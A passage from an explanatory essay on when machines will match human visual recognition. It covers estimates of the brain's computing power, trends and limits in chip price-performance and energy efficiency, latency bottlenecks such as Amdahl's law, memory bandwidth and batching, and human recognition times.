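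A fourth method estimates the brain's computing speed from how fast it moves information. AI Impacts took the ratio of communication to computation in eight supercomputers, applied it to the brain, and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic range. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and sees a less than 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10²¹. These probabilities are his own judgments, and he stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

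### Whether the retina is a fair sample

The retina does more than detect edges and motion. According to Carlsmith, it also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, and adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. Moravec's 100 instructions don't cover these functions.

Two neural networks suggest how much computing power a more detailed model of the retina might need. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained one to predict the output of ganglion cells in salamanders looking at natural scenes, and Batty and colleagues did the same for primates. Carlsmith estimates that the networks need roughly 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s per ganglion cell, whereas Moravec assumed 1,000 instructions per second. For a million cells, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, as much as Moravec's later estimates for the whole brain.

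These figures are probably too high. The salamander network uses about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell when it predicts about ten cells. This would fall to about 10⁷ only if the same network served 2,500 cells, which nobody had tried. Both networks also have to reproduce the timing of spikes, which a machine may not need in order to see. Carlsmith notes that programs that recognise objects in much larger images use about as much computation as the salamander network uses on a patch of 50 by 50 pixels. It would be odd if the retina needed more computation to prepare an image than a program needs to prepare it and identify what is in it.

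The step from retina to brain is just as uncertain. Carlsmith compares several ways to scale up Moravec's 10⁹ calculations a second:

| Scale by | Brain divided by retina | Whole-brain estimate, calculations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² |
| Volume or mass | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Number of synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |

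The range for volume and mass is wide because the sources disagree about the size of the retina. Moravec put its weight at 0.02 grams, while the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams. With Sarpeshkar's figure, Moravec's method gives an estimate of the brain's computing power about 25 times lower.

Moravec defended scaling by volume by arguing that evolution could use two small neurons or one large one for the same energy and material. Sandberg preferred to count neurons because the retina and the brain differ in structure and face different constraints. The retina, for instance, has to fit inside the eye and let light through. Both measures are questionable even within the brain. The cerebellum, which helps to control movement, has about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but only 10 percent of its mass, so scaling by neurons would assign it most of the brain's computing power, while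 scaling by mass would assign it only a tenth.

Cortex might also do more computing than the retina for its size, since its neurons have more connections, more feedback loops and probably more capacity to learn. Moravec suspected the opposite, because vision matters so much for survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Several retina specialists whom Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. Nobody has measured computation per gram in either tissue, so the table's thousandfold range fairly reflects the uncertainty in this step.

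### What an instruction count measures

If a program does a job with 100 instructions, 100 are enough, but another program might need only ten. Moravec's count therefore can't establish the minimum that vision requires. It isn't a safe maximum either, because his programs did only part of the retina's job.

Counting synapses or neurons has a similar problem, which Carlsmith illustrates with a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The V100 actually performs about 10¹⁴, or 200,000 times fewer. Estimates from synapses could be too high for the same reason. Recordings suggest that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often varies in only about ten independent ways, so a program might be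 able to track about ten variables instead of every cell. But an estimate can be too low if it omits an important mechanism.

Recognition doesn't require the whole brain, so a forecaster can estimate the computing power it needs from a program that recognises images. Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that needs about 10⁹ operations per picture and roughly matches people on a standard test with 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that rate the program needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To allow for more detailed images, unfamiliar photographs and other human advantages, he multiplies this by 10, 100 or 1,000, and admits that part of the largest factor came "out of thin air". Human-level classification would then take 10¹¹ to 10¹³ FLOP/s.

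Carlsmith then estimates the whole brain's computing power by guessing what share of its capacity classification uses. With shares between 0.003 and 1 percent, he gets 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The share is hard even to define, as he acknowledges, because the visual cortex also handles information about movement, location and expectation. In one study of 307 neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, the displayed image explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons.

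A forecast about recognition can be made without that guess, as Schmidhuber's was, by using the figure for classification directly. Such a forecast applies only to naming what is in a picture. A program that also locates several objects needs about 300 times as many operations per picture, and human vision also includes judging depth and predicting what will happen next.

### The spread in years

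The table uses the crossing formula to convert each estimate into a date, starting from Moravec's 500 MIPS in 1998 and counting one instruction as one floating-point operation. Under Grace's conversion, Moravec's 100 million MIPS is about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which would make his crossing date two and a half years earlier if computing power doubles every 18 months.

| Estimate | Speed needed, FLOP/s | Crossing at T = 18 months | Crossing at T = 24 months |
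|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, from Carlsmith | 10¹¹ to 10¹³ | 2009 to 2019 | 2013 to 2027 |
| Whole brain, Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 2024 | 2033 |
| Whole brain, Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 2019 to 2039 | 2027 to 2053 |
| Spiking neural network, Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁸ | 2044 | 2060 |
| Electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom | 10²² | 2064 | 2086 |
| Metabolome, Sandberg and Bostrom | 10²⁵ | 2079 | 2106 |

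At the faster rate, with computing power doubling every 18 months, Carlsmith's ten-thousandfold range for the whole brain equals 20 years of growth, and Moravec's revisions from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ equal ten. The arrival date depends most on what the machine has to do. At that rate, a machine that simulates the brain's chemistry would arrive at least 60 years after one that names pictures as well as people do.

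Grace made a similar comparison in 2015 by pricing the hardware implied by the estimates of Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom. Hardware equivalent to a human brain cost between $3 an hour and $1 trillion an hour, which put the date it would become affordable in "a half-century long haze". Much of that uncertainty comes from the estimates for simulating the brain in detail. Those estimates matter for copying a brain, but a machine can recognise a face without simulating brain chemistry.

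## How fast chips improve and what slows them

Estimating when chips will meet any of these requirements depends on the doubling time, which the tables so far hold fixed at 12, 18 or 24 months. Chips have never improved at one rate for as long as the tables assume. By Moravec's figures, growth in price-performance accelerated until the late 1990s, and later measurements show slower growth. The speed of a single processor, which is what most people once meant by a faster computer, has grown very little since the mid-2000s. Smaller transistors used to be faster, and the reason they were helps explain this slowdown.

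### Dennard scaling

A processor consists of logic gates, small groups of transistors that switch their output between 0 and 1. Each switch charges or discharges the gate's output and the wire attached to it, which turns electrical energy into heat. A gate that switches in every clock cycle uses this much power:

P = C × V² × f

C is the capacitance, the charge needed to raise the output by one volt. V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second.

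In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) goes through the steps. Each gate takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit on the chip. The wires get shorter, so C falls to 1/k. V also falls to 1/k, and because power depends on its square, this saves a factor of k². The smaller gates switch k times faster, so f can rise by k. Multiplying these together gives the power used by each square millimetre of chip:

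k² × (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1

The factor k was typically 1.4 for each generation of chips, so each one had twice as many gates, running 40 percent faster, without the chip getting hotter.

Real chips never followed the rule exactly. Manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s so that chips would work with other equipment. Kogge (2011) estimates in his lecture slides, *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, that before 2004 the voltage fell only as k to the power 0.7. On that estimate, power per area rose by about 22 percent a generation. Chips could tolerate the increase for a while because early chips ran cool.

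### Why clock speeds stopped rising

The voltage stopped falling at around 1 volt. Much below that, silicon transistors leak far more current when they are supposed to be off, according to course notes from the University of Cambridge. The insulating layer inside each transistor had also become too thin. According to *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), significant current leaks through once that layer is less than seven atoms thick.

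The table shows what happens to the calculation when the voltage stays where it is.

| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates per unit area | k² | k² | k² |
| Capacitance of each gate (C) | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage squared (V²) | 1/k² | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency (f) | k | k | 1 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | k² | k |

With k at 1.4, a fixed voltage and a rising clock speed double the heat from each square millimetre every generation, so it grows eightfold in three generations. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) put the practical limit on cooling in a mass-market machine at a few hundred watts per chip. Chipmakers therefore stopped raising the clock speed. Heat per square millimetre still grows by 40 percent a generation at a fixed clock speed (last column), so they also had to find other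 ways to save power.

This sharply slowed growth in the speed of single processors. The National Research Council found that clock rates grew about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and projected that they would grow about twofold per decade afterwards. The doubling time would therefore rise from 1.5 years to ten. Moravec's 17.6 doublings would take 176 years at the slower rate.

Transistors kept shrinking, however, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. In Kogge's plots of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, clock speeds level off after 2004, but total speed continues to double roughly every year because the number of cores rises so quickly.

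More cores help only if programmers can divide the work among them. In 2011, the National Research Council saw no alternative to parallel chips and no good general way to program them. Developers had found uses for two or four cores, mostly by running separate tasks on each. The council warned that growth in computing performance would end unless parallel programming became widespread.

Recognition turned out to be a task that can be divided into parts that run in parallel. A neural network that labels an image does millions of multiplications and additions, and many of them don't depend on one another's results. A GPU has many simple arithmetic units, so it can do these calculations at the same time. Brooks called this a lucky break for GPU manufacturers, who had designed the chips to draw video game graphics.

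Brooks also thinks it is "a bit of a sleight of hand" to put GPUs on the same curve as earlier processors, because the measure has changed. He is right that this isn't Moore's law in its original sense, and that a GPU does little to speed up a program whose steps must run in sequence. But forecasting machine recognition depends on how fast chips run recognition programs, and the new measure is more relevant for those, though it is a better guide to throughput than to latency.

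### What a dollar buys

GPU price-performance grew steadily, but more slowly than forecasters in the 1990s expected. Epoch AI collected prices and speeds for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. The price-performance of GPUs commonly used in machine learning research doubled faster, every 2.07 years. Epoch AI suspects that part of this difference comes from laboratories choosing more expensive GPUs over time.

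Earlier estimates of the doubling time for GPUs ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, partly because researchers measured different things. One 2019 analysis found a doubling time of 4.4 years for arithmetic on 32-bit numbers and 1.8 years for a specialised operation on 16-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for neural networks. It tracked the best chip available at each date, so the 1.8-year estimate relied on only nine data points.

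For the years since 2023, Epoch AI uses a different method. It takes 24 AI chips for which it has both sales and price data, adds up the performance of all the units sold in a quarter, and divides by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. It measures performance as a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so that a chip doesn't count as twice as fast for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Over the 12 quarters to the end of 2025, the trend in performance per dollar was up 49 percent a year, a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, so ten more doublings at this pace could take 14 to 23 years.

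Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most of the money still went on Nvidia's H100 and similar chips. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The whole series covers a 2.5-fold improvement, or 1.3 doublings, and most of it comes from this one change of product, so it is little evidence for a constant rate. A longer comparison gives some support, since the 37-fold gain per dollar between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300 of 2025 is also one doubling every 1.7 years.

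These are peak speeds from the makers' specifications. The speed a buyer gets also depends on the software, the connections between chips and how quickly memory can supply data. Prices are uncertain too. Epoch AI uses one representative price for most chips, and it counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes them look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

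Gains in energy efficiency (operations per joule) and transistor density (transistors per unit area) have also slowed. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites earlier measurements of energy efficiency, and *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) examines transistor density. The table lists the rates.

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time | Source |
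|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a single processor | Before 2004 | 1.5 years | National Research Council |
| Speed of a single processor | From 2004, partly forecast | 10 years | National Research Council |
| Operations per joule | 1946 to 2000 | 1.5 years | Ho and colleagues |
| Operations per joule | After 2000 | 2.7 years | Ho and colleagues |
| Transistor density | Moore's forecast of 1975 | 2 years | Zhang |
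| Transistor density | Around 2022 | More than 3 years | Zhang |
| GPU speed per dollar | 2006 to 2021 | 2.46 years | Epoch AI |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |

Zhang argues that a curve whose growth rate declines slowly fits the data better than any exponential. In Zhang's formula, the logarithm of transistor density rises in proportion to t / ln(t) rather than t, where t is the number of years since 1943. Density never stops growing on this curve, but each doubling takes a little longer than the last. The formula describes past data but not the mechanism behind it, so it can't rule out another burst like the one with Blackwell.

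### Computing power bought with more money

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown much faster, roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Better chips explain only part of this growth. If performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, spending has to grow about 68 percent a year to produce the 2.5-fold increase.

Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $3.8 billion on these chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, 16 times as much. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period, so the computing power sold rose about 40-fold. That is 5.3 doublings, and higher spending accounts for four of them.

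Someone with a fixed budget for reading envelopes or inspecting parts gets only the remaining factor of 1.3. Spending can't keep growing at 68 percent a year for very long, because $60 billion a quarter would become about $600 billion a quarter by the spring of 2030. Recognition programs can still benefit indirectly from the spending boom, because a company that trains a model on an enormous cluster can let millions of people use it.

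### What a transistor costs

Cost per component kept falling for decades after Moore described the trend in 1965. In *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*, James writes that cost per transistor historically fell 20 to 30 percent a year.

That fall has probably ended for the most advanced chips. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC about $5.40 to make in the 5 nm generation. The cost stayed roughly flat into the 3 nm generation and began to rise at 2 nm. For A16, the generation after that, Bajarin expects about $11, with a range from the high single digits to the low teens. Six more years of the old decline would have brought the $5.40 down to between about 60 cents and $1.40.

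These figures come from analyst Bajarin's private model, and TSMC doesn't publish its own. He is more confident that the figures are rising than about any particular value. He attributes the rise mainly to the price of factories. Building capacity for 50,000 wafers a month (a wafer is the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips) cost about $16 billion for the 5 nm generation and costs an estimated $28 to $30 billion for 2 nm and A16. Manufacturers once reused 60 to 70 percent of their equipment in the next generation, but they can now reuse much less because the newest transistors have a different shape and draw their power from the back of the chip. Defects also ruin a meaningful share of large AI chips, the same problem that limited Moore's circuits in 1965.

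Performance per dollar keeps rising even though transistors are getting more expensive, because transistors make up very little of a chip's price. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, which cost about $430 to make at $5.40 per billion. Ho and colleagues cite a selling price of $30,000. The rest of that price pays for memory, packaging, testing, design and profit. Even if transistors doubled in cost, the manufacturer would have to raise the price by only a few hundred dollars.

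Nvidia and its competitors have raised performance by getting more arithmetic out of each transistor, for example with circuits that only multiply blocks of low-precision numbers. They have some room left to improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 uses roughly ten times as many transistors per multiplication as a bare multiplying circuit would need, though they don't know how much of that overhead designers can remove. Lower profits would also improve price-performance. Bajarin puts gross margins on GPUs at around 75 percent, so selling them at cost would give a one-time fourfold improvement, or two doublings.

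In 2026, prices rose instead. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reports that TSMC had raised its capacity for 3 nm chips to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter but still couldn't meet demand, and forecasts a 15 percent price increase in the second half of the year. Further increases of up to 10 percent are likely in 2027. 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다*, attributes them to more expensive materials and equipment and the expense of new factories in the United States, Japan and Germany. TSMC declined to discuss specific prices but said it sets them by long-term customer value and strategy, not short-term market conditions. But demand also matters. Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices*, reports that orders for AI chips have given TSMC and Samsung more power over what they charge.

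High-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor, is also scarce. Bajarin reports that buyers have already claimed nearly all that manufacturers can make into 2028.

Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025, so the 49 percent trend doesn't include these increases. They may be temporary, since high prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories. But in a forecast about a $1,000 machine, a few years of rising prices push the date back as much as a few years of slow progress in chips.

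### How much energy a calculation needs

Physics sets a minimum for the energy as well. Landauer's principle, which Carlsmith used to put an upper limit on the brain's computing, says that a computer that erases one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Switching a logic gate in a modern chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times the minimum.

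Ordinary chips cannot close most of that difference. A transistor running at Landauer's minimum would make constant errors because random heat could flip it. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times that energy, and use a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules for each switch. They assume that multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes at least 30 to 3,000 switches.

Charging a chip's wires also takes energy, in proportion to their length, their capacitance per centimetre and the square of the voltage. The capacitance per centimetre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Wires get shorter as transistors shrink, but Ho and colleagues note that the industry's own roadmap projects that the spacing between transistor gates will fall only from 48 nanometres in the 3 nm generation to 38 by 2037. (The "3 nm" is the generation's name, not the size of any part.) The voltage could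 fall from about 0.7 volts to perhaps 0.1 at the lowest.

Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and calculated the efficiency each time. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. Converted to 16-bit numbers, that is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100. The uncertainty is large, with a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

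A 200-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings. At the rate since 2000, one doubling every 2.7 years, that would take about 21 years from 2023, until the mid-2040s. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 2037 to 2050. A chip at the central estimate of the limit could perform about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, the power that the brain uses. That is above the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain, but below the top of his range. So present chip technology may well be able to match the brain's computing on the same power, but the estimates leave this uncertain.

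Energy efficiency also limits price-performance in the long run. Ho and colleagues calculate that running a $30,000 H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chips became free and nothing else changed, the cost of computing would fall only elevenfold. Any further improvement would have to come from cheaper electricity or chips that use less of it.

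The estimate applies to digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of each switch as heat. It leaves out optical and analog computing, chips that calculate inside the memory, and reversible computing, in which circuits recover most of that energy. Ho and colleagues consider reversible circuits very hard to build with today's technology.

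### The reply that something has always come next

People who expect the growth to continue reply that engineers have wrongly predicted the end of progress in chips many times. Moravec described two such episodes.

In the mid-1970s, the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them. Experienced engineers wrote articles explaining why chips would soon stop improving. They expected random variation to ruin most components, because each contained so few impurity atoms. Wires were beginning to interfere with one another, chips would produce too much heat, and radiation was making small memory cells lose their contents. Within a few years, manufacturers had switched to light of shorter wavelengths, found more precise ways to implant impurities, lowered the voltage and improved the insulation. Moravec wrote that many of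 these solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, but that the worried engineers had barely noticed them because they were busy perfecting existing methods.

The second wave of warnings came in 1996, when scientific magazines and national newspapers reported that progress might end in only a decade. New factories were about to cost a billion dollars each. Details were reaching 0.1 micrometres, and electrons would soon leak out of the transistors by quantum tunnelling. Wires were crowding out components, and heat was rising again. Moravec replied that expensive factories were a sign of a large and competitive industry, and that new kinds of components were ready to replace the existing ones.

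Such warnings have continued. The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* cites forecasts that Moore's law would end by around 2025. But *TSMC's 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (Sohail, 2026) reports that one of TSMC's plants was already making 20,000 wafers of 2 nm chips a month in July 2026.

Moravec's explanation of why the early warnings failed is more useful than a count of the failures. He argues that research laboratories hold a stock of untried ideas, which manufacturers pay to develop once the old methods stop working. If he is right, a list of unsolved engineering problems is weak evidence that progress is about to end. Later developments fit his explanation. In 2007, manufacturers replaced the leaking insulation with a layer based on hafnium oxide. James describes how they then changed the shape of the transistor and are now assembling processors from several smaller chips and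 stacking components vertically. Manufacturers also still have the money to develop new methods, though Bajarin thinks that without AI, rising costs would have slowed the leading edge drastically.

The 1996 warnings were partly right, though. Leakage and heat stopped voltages from falling and clock speeds from rising about eight years later, within the decade the articles had given. Lowering the voltage had been one of the remedies of the 1970s, but by 2004 engineers could no longer rely on it. Moravec didn't foresee this. He expected the pace to quicken as single-electron transistors and quantum dots, which rely on the wave behaviour of electrons, took over, but the industry chose other replacements. The National Research Council's warning has also held up fairly well. In 2011 it doubted that transistor density could keep growing at its existing pace for more than 10 to 15 years, and by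 2022 Zhang found that the doubling time had passed three years.

Replacement technologies also tend to improve something different from what came before. Shekhar Borkar, a chip designer, argued that engineers have always found a way to extend Moore's law. His example, as Data Center Knowledge reports, was the move to several cores when clock speeds levelled off. Throughput continued to grow, but after more than 20 years single-core speed has still not returned to its old rate of growth. Progress therefore looks unbroken if measured only by total computing power, even though the trends in clock speed, supply voltage and cost per transistor have ended.

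The supercomputing specialist Dan Reed described the history as long periods of one approach, each ending in an abrupt change to another. In HPCwire's *ISC Keynote* (2023), he said that the multicore approach had stalled in 2017 and that costs and energy use were still growing. On this account, the next approach may well arrive, but nobody can say how long the change will take or how fast the new approach will improve, and a forecast with a fixed doubling time needs both.

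How much this matters depends on the size of the gap. Five more doublings of efficiency would be within Ho and colleagues' central estimate for today's kind of chip. Twenty doublings would be a millionfold improvement, thousands of times more than that estimate, and would require a type of computer that nobody yet makes on a large scale.

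## Why faster chips shorten recognition time less than in proportion

Each doubling of chip performance lets a computer do twice as much arithmetic per second, but arithmetic takes up only part of the time between an event and the response to it. A camera has to collect light, the image has to reach the processor, and the response often involves physical movement. A processor ten times faster does not speed up these steps, so latency falls by less than a factor of ten. These steps limit throughput less, because a machine can start on the next image before it has finished with the last.

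### From light to response

Suppose a machine watches parts go by on a conveyor belt and uses an arm to push the cracked ones off. The arm starts to move 100 milliseconds (ms) after the camera's shutter opens. The times below are invented but plausible.

| Stage | Time now | With a processor ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: the sensor collects light | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Readout: the sensor sends the image down a cable | 8 ms | 8 ms |
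| Preparation: the computer resizes the image and copies it to the GPU | 5 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Recognition: the image passes through the network's layers | 55 ms | 5.5 ms |
| Decision: a program weighs the result and chooses an action | 10 ms | 1 ms |
| Action: the motor builds up force | 12 ms | 12 ms |
| Total | 100 ms | 37 ms |

The exposure time a camera needs depends on how much light there is, because a shorter exposure catches fewer photons and makes the image grainier. If the camera takes 30 images a second, an event that happens between two images may also go unrecorded for up to 33 ms.

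The recognition stage is also a sequence. A neural network consists of layers, and each layer calculates new numbers from the previous layer's output. Even though a GPU can do the multiplications within a layer at the same time, it can't start the tenth layer for an image until it has finished the ninth. Since clock speeds stopped rising, chips have gained most of their speed by doing more calculations at once, which helps less with a long chain of small steps.

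### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that adding processors to a computer would bring limited gains, because part of every program has to run in sequence. The formula that now carries his name applies to any process that engineers speed up only in part. Let p be the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s the factor by which that part gets faster:

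speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

On the conveyor belt, a faster processor affects 70 of the 100 ms, so p is 0.7. With s = 10, the speedup is 1 / (0.3 + 0.07), or about 2.7, which gives the 37 ms in the table. A processor 100 times as fast would bring the time down to 30.7 ms, and no processor could bring it below 30 ms.

The early doublings therefore bring most of the benefit. The first saves 35 ms, the second 17.5 ms and the fifth only about 2 ms.

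This also changes the formula for the crossing date. Let F be the time that faster chips leave unchanged, V the time that they shorten, and H the time a person takes. The machine draws level when F + V/2^(t/T) equals H, which gives:

years to crossing = T × log₂(V / (H − F))

The table applies this to the conveyor belt, with F = 30 ms and V = 70 ms.

| Time a person takes | Doublings if the whole 100 ms shrank | Doublings with 30 ms fixed |
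|---|---|---|
| 65 ms | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 50 ms | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 35 ms | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 31 ms | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| 30 ms or less | 1.7 or more | Never |

A fixed delay, F, hardly matters while the chip-dependent time, H, is much larger, but it matters much more as H shrinks toward F. People need more than 100 ms to respond to anything they see, so a fixed delay of 30 ms wouldn't stop a machine from overtaking them, though it would limit how far ahead the machine could get.

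The factory could shorten the 30 ms by installing brighter lamps, a sensor with faster readout and a stronger motor. But these parts improve at their own rates, which a forecaster can't predict from a graph of chip performance.

### Gustafson's reply

John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, replied in 1988 that people who buy a faster computer usually give it a bigger job and wait about as long as before. His group had programs that ran more than 1,000 times faster on 1,024 processors than on one, provided the size of the problem grew with the number of processors.

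His version measures p on the new machine, as the share of its running time that goes to the part that benefits:

scaled speedup = (1 − p) + p × s

If the factory keeps the total time at 100 ms and uses the faster processor to do ten times as much work in the same 70 ms, the scaled speedup is 0.3 + 7, or 7.3. The old machine would have needed 730 ms for the same job. The factory might use the extra work to process an image with ten times as many pixels, which shows finer cracks.

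Amdahl and Gustafson don't contradict each other, since Amdahl holds the task fixed and Gustafson holds the time fixed. But Gustafson's reply gives no reason to forecast lower latency in machine perception. With more computing power, the factory gets a better inspection, but the arm still moves 100 ms after the shutter opens.

### Moving the data

Even the part of the work that a chip does speed up often depends less on arithmetic than on memory. A network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, sit in memory chips beside the processor, which has to fetch them before it can multiply anything. If a task needs N operations and has to move D bytes, on a chip that does A operations and moves B bytes a second, then:

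time ≥ the larger of N/A and D/B

At its peak, Nvidia's H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and it reads about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory. It therefore has to do about 300 operations for each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy.

A large model answering one user spends far more time reading its weights from memory than doing arithmetic. It writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and must read all its weights for each token. With 20 billion weights of two bytes each, that means reading 40 billion bytes, which takes 12 ms. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per weight, takes 0.04 ms. If the next chip did arithmetic ten times as fast but had the same memory, the user would notice no difference.

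Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. From the V100 of 2017 to the H100 of 2022, Nvidia's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic rose about eightfold, while memory bandwidth rose less than fourfold. For a program limited by memory bandwidth, a prediction based on arithmetic speed would therefore have overestimated the speedup by more than a factor of two.

Small image classifiers can be limited by the time it takes to start each layer of the program. The heavier of the two photograph-sorting programs in Reddi and colleagues' benchmark uses 8.2 billion operations per picture, which an H100 at its peak could do in about 8 microseconds. Fetching the program's 25 million or so weights takes about 15 microseconds. But the program has some 50 layers, and if each takes 5 microseconds to start, that adds 250 microseconds. Arithmetic is then only about 3 percent of the total, so even infinitely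 fast arithmetic would save almost nothing. Engineers can reduce the overhead by merging layers or scheduling them in advance, and in Nvidia's benchmarks its recent chips process a small batch of pictures in under a millisecond. This is already so much faster than a person that the remaining inefficiency hardly affects the comparison.

### Why batches raise throughput and can lengthen latency

The usual remedy for idle arithmetic units is to process many images together. The chip then fetches each weight and starts each layer only once for the whole batch, so it does more arithmetic per byte and spends less time per image on starting layers.

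Suppose a chip needs 2 ms per batch plus 0.1 ms per image, and 1,000 images arrive each second.

| Images per batch | Time per batch | Maximum throughput | Longest latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 ms | 476 a second | Grows without limit |
| 4 | 2.4 ms | 1,667 a second | 5.4 ms |
| 32 | 5.2 ms | 6,154 a second | 36.2 ms |
| 128 | 14.8 ms | 8,649 a second | 141.8 ms |

In the last three rows, most of the delay comes from the first image in a batch waiting for the others to arrive. In the top row, the chip processes images one at a time and can't keep up with 1,000 a second, so a queue builds and the wait keeps growing. A small batch therefore shortens latency when the machine is busy, but a large one lengthens it.

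A car with one camera gains little from batching, because at 30 images a second, a batch of 32 would take more than a second to fill. A photo service with millions of users fills the same batch almost at once. Reddi and colleagues included this trade-off between throughput and delay in their tests. In the test that imitates an online service, the heavier program has to return 99 percent of its answers within 15 ms, so a company can't raise its throughput score simply by making the batches bigger.

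### How long people take

People have three different recognition times, and comparisons with machines often mix them up.

The shortest of these times is how long a person needs to see a picture to recognize it. Mary Potter and colleagues at MIT showed people rapid sequences of six or twelve photographs and asked whether any had fitted a description, such as a smiling couple. People did better than chance even when each photograph stayed up for only 13 ms. Other researchers disputed this after finding that people did no better than chance at 27 ms when the pictures masked one another more thoroughly.

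The brain goes on processing a picture after it has left the screen, so 13 ms on screen doesn't mean that recognition takes 13 ms. In computing terms, 13 ms per picture is closer to a throughput, about 77 pictures a second, and we can infer very little about latency from it.

The brain takes much longer to categorise a picture. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues flashed photographs for 20 ms and asked people to respond only if they saw an animal. Electrical signals from the scalp began to differ between animal and non-animal pictures about 150 ms after the flash. The fastest reliable hand responses in such tasks come after roughly 250 ms, although people can start to move their eyes towards an animal after about 120 ms.

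Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024), in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, describe two accounts of what the brain does in that time. In one, signals pass through a series of stages from image to category, much as in a standard neural network. In the other, the brain has a model of how scenes produce images and looks for the scene that best explains what the eye received, which typically takes repeated steps. They suspect the brain combines the two. If each stage takes about 10 ms, only about 15 can run in a row before the signals diverge, so the quickest categorisations probably can't involve much repetition.

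The full response takes longest because the person also has to choose an action and carry it out. In Thorpe's experiment it took about 450 ms, three times as long as the first sign of recognition in the brain. Comparing that figure with a program's computing time includes the time a person's muscles take but omits the time a machine's camera and motor would take.

### What people do with more time

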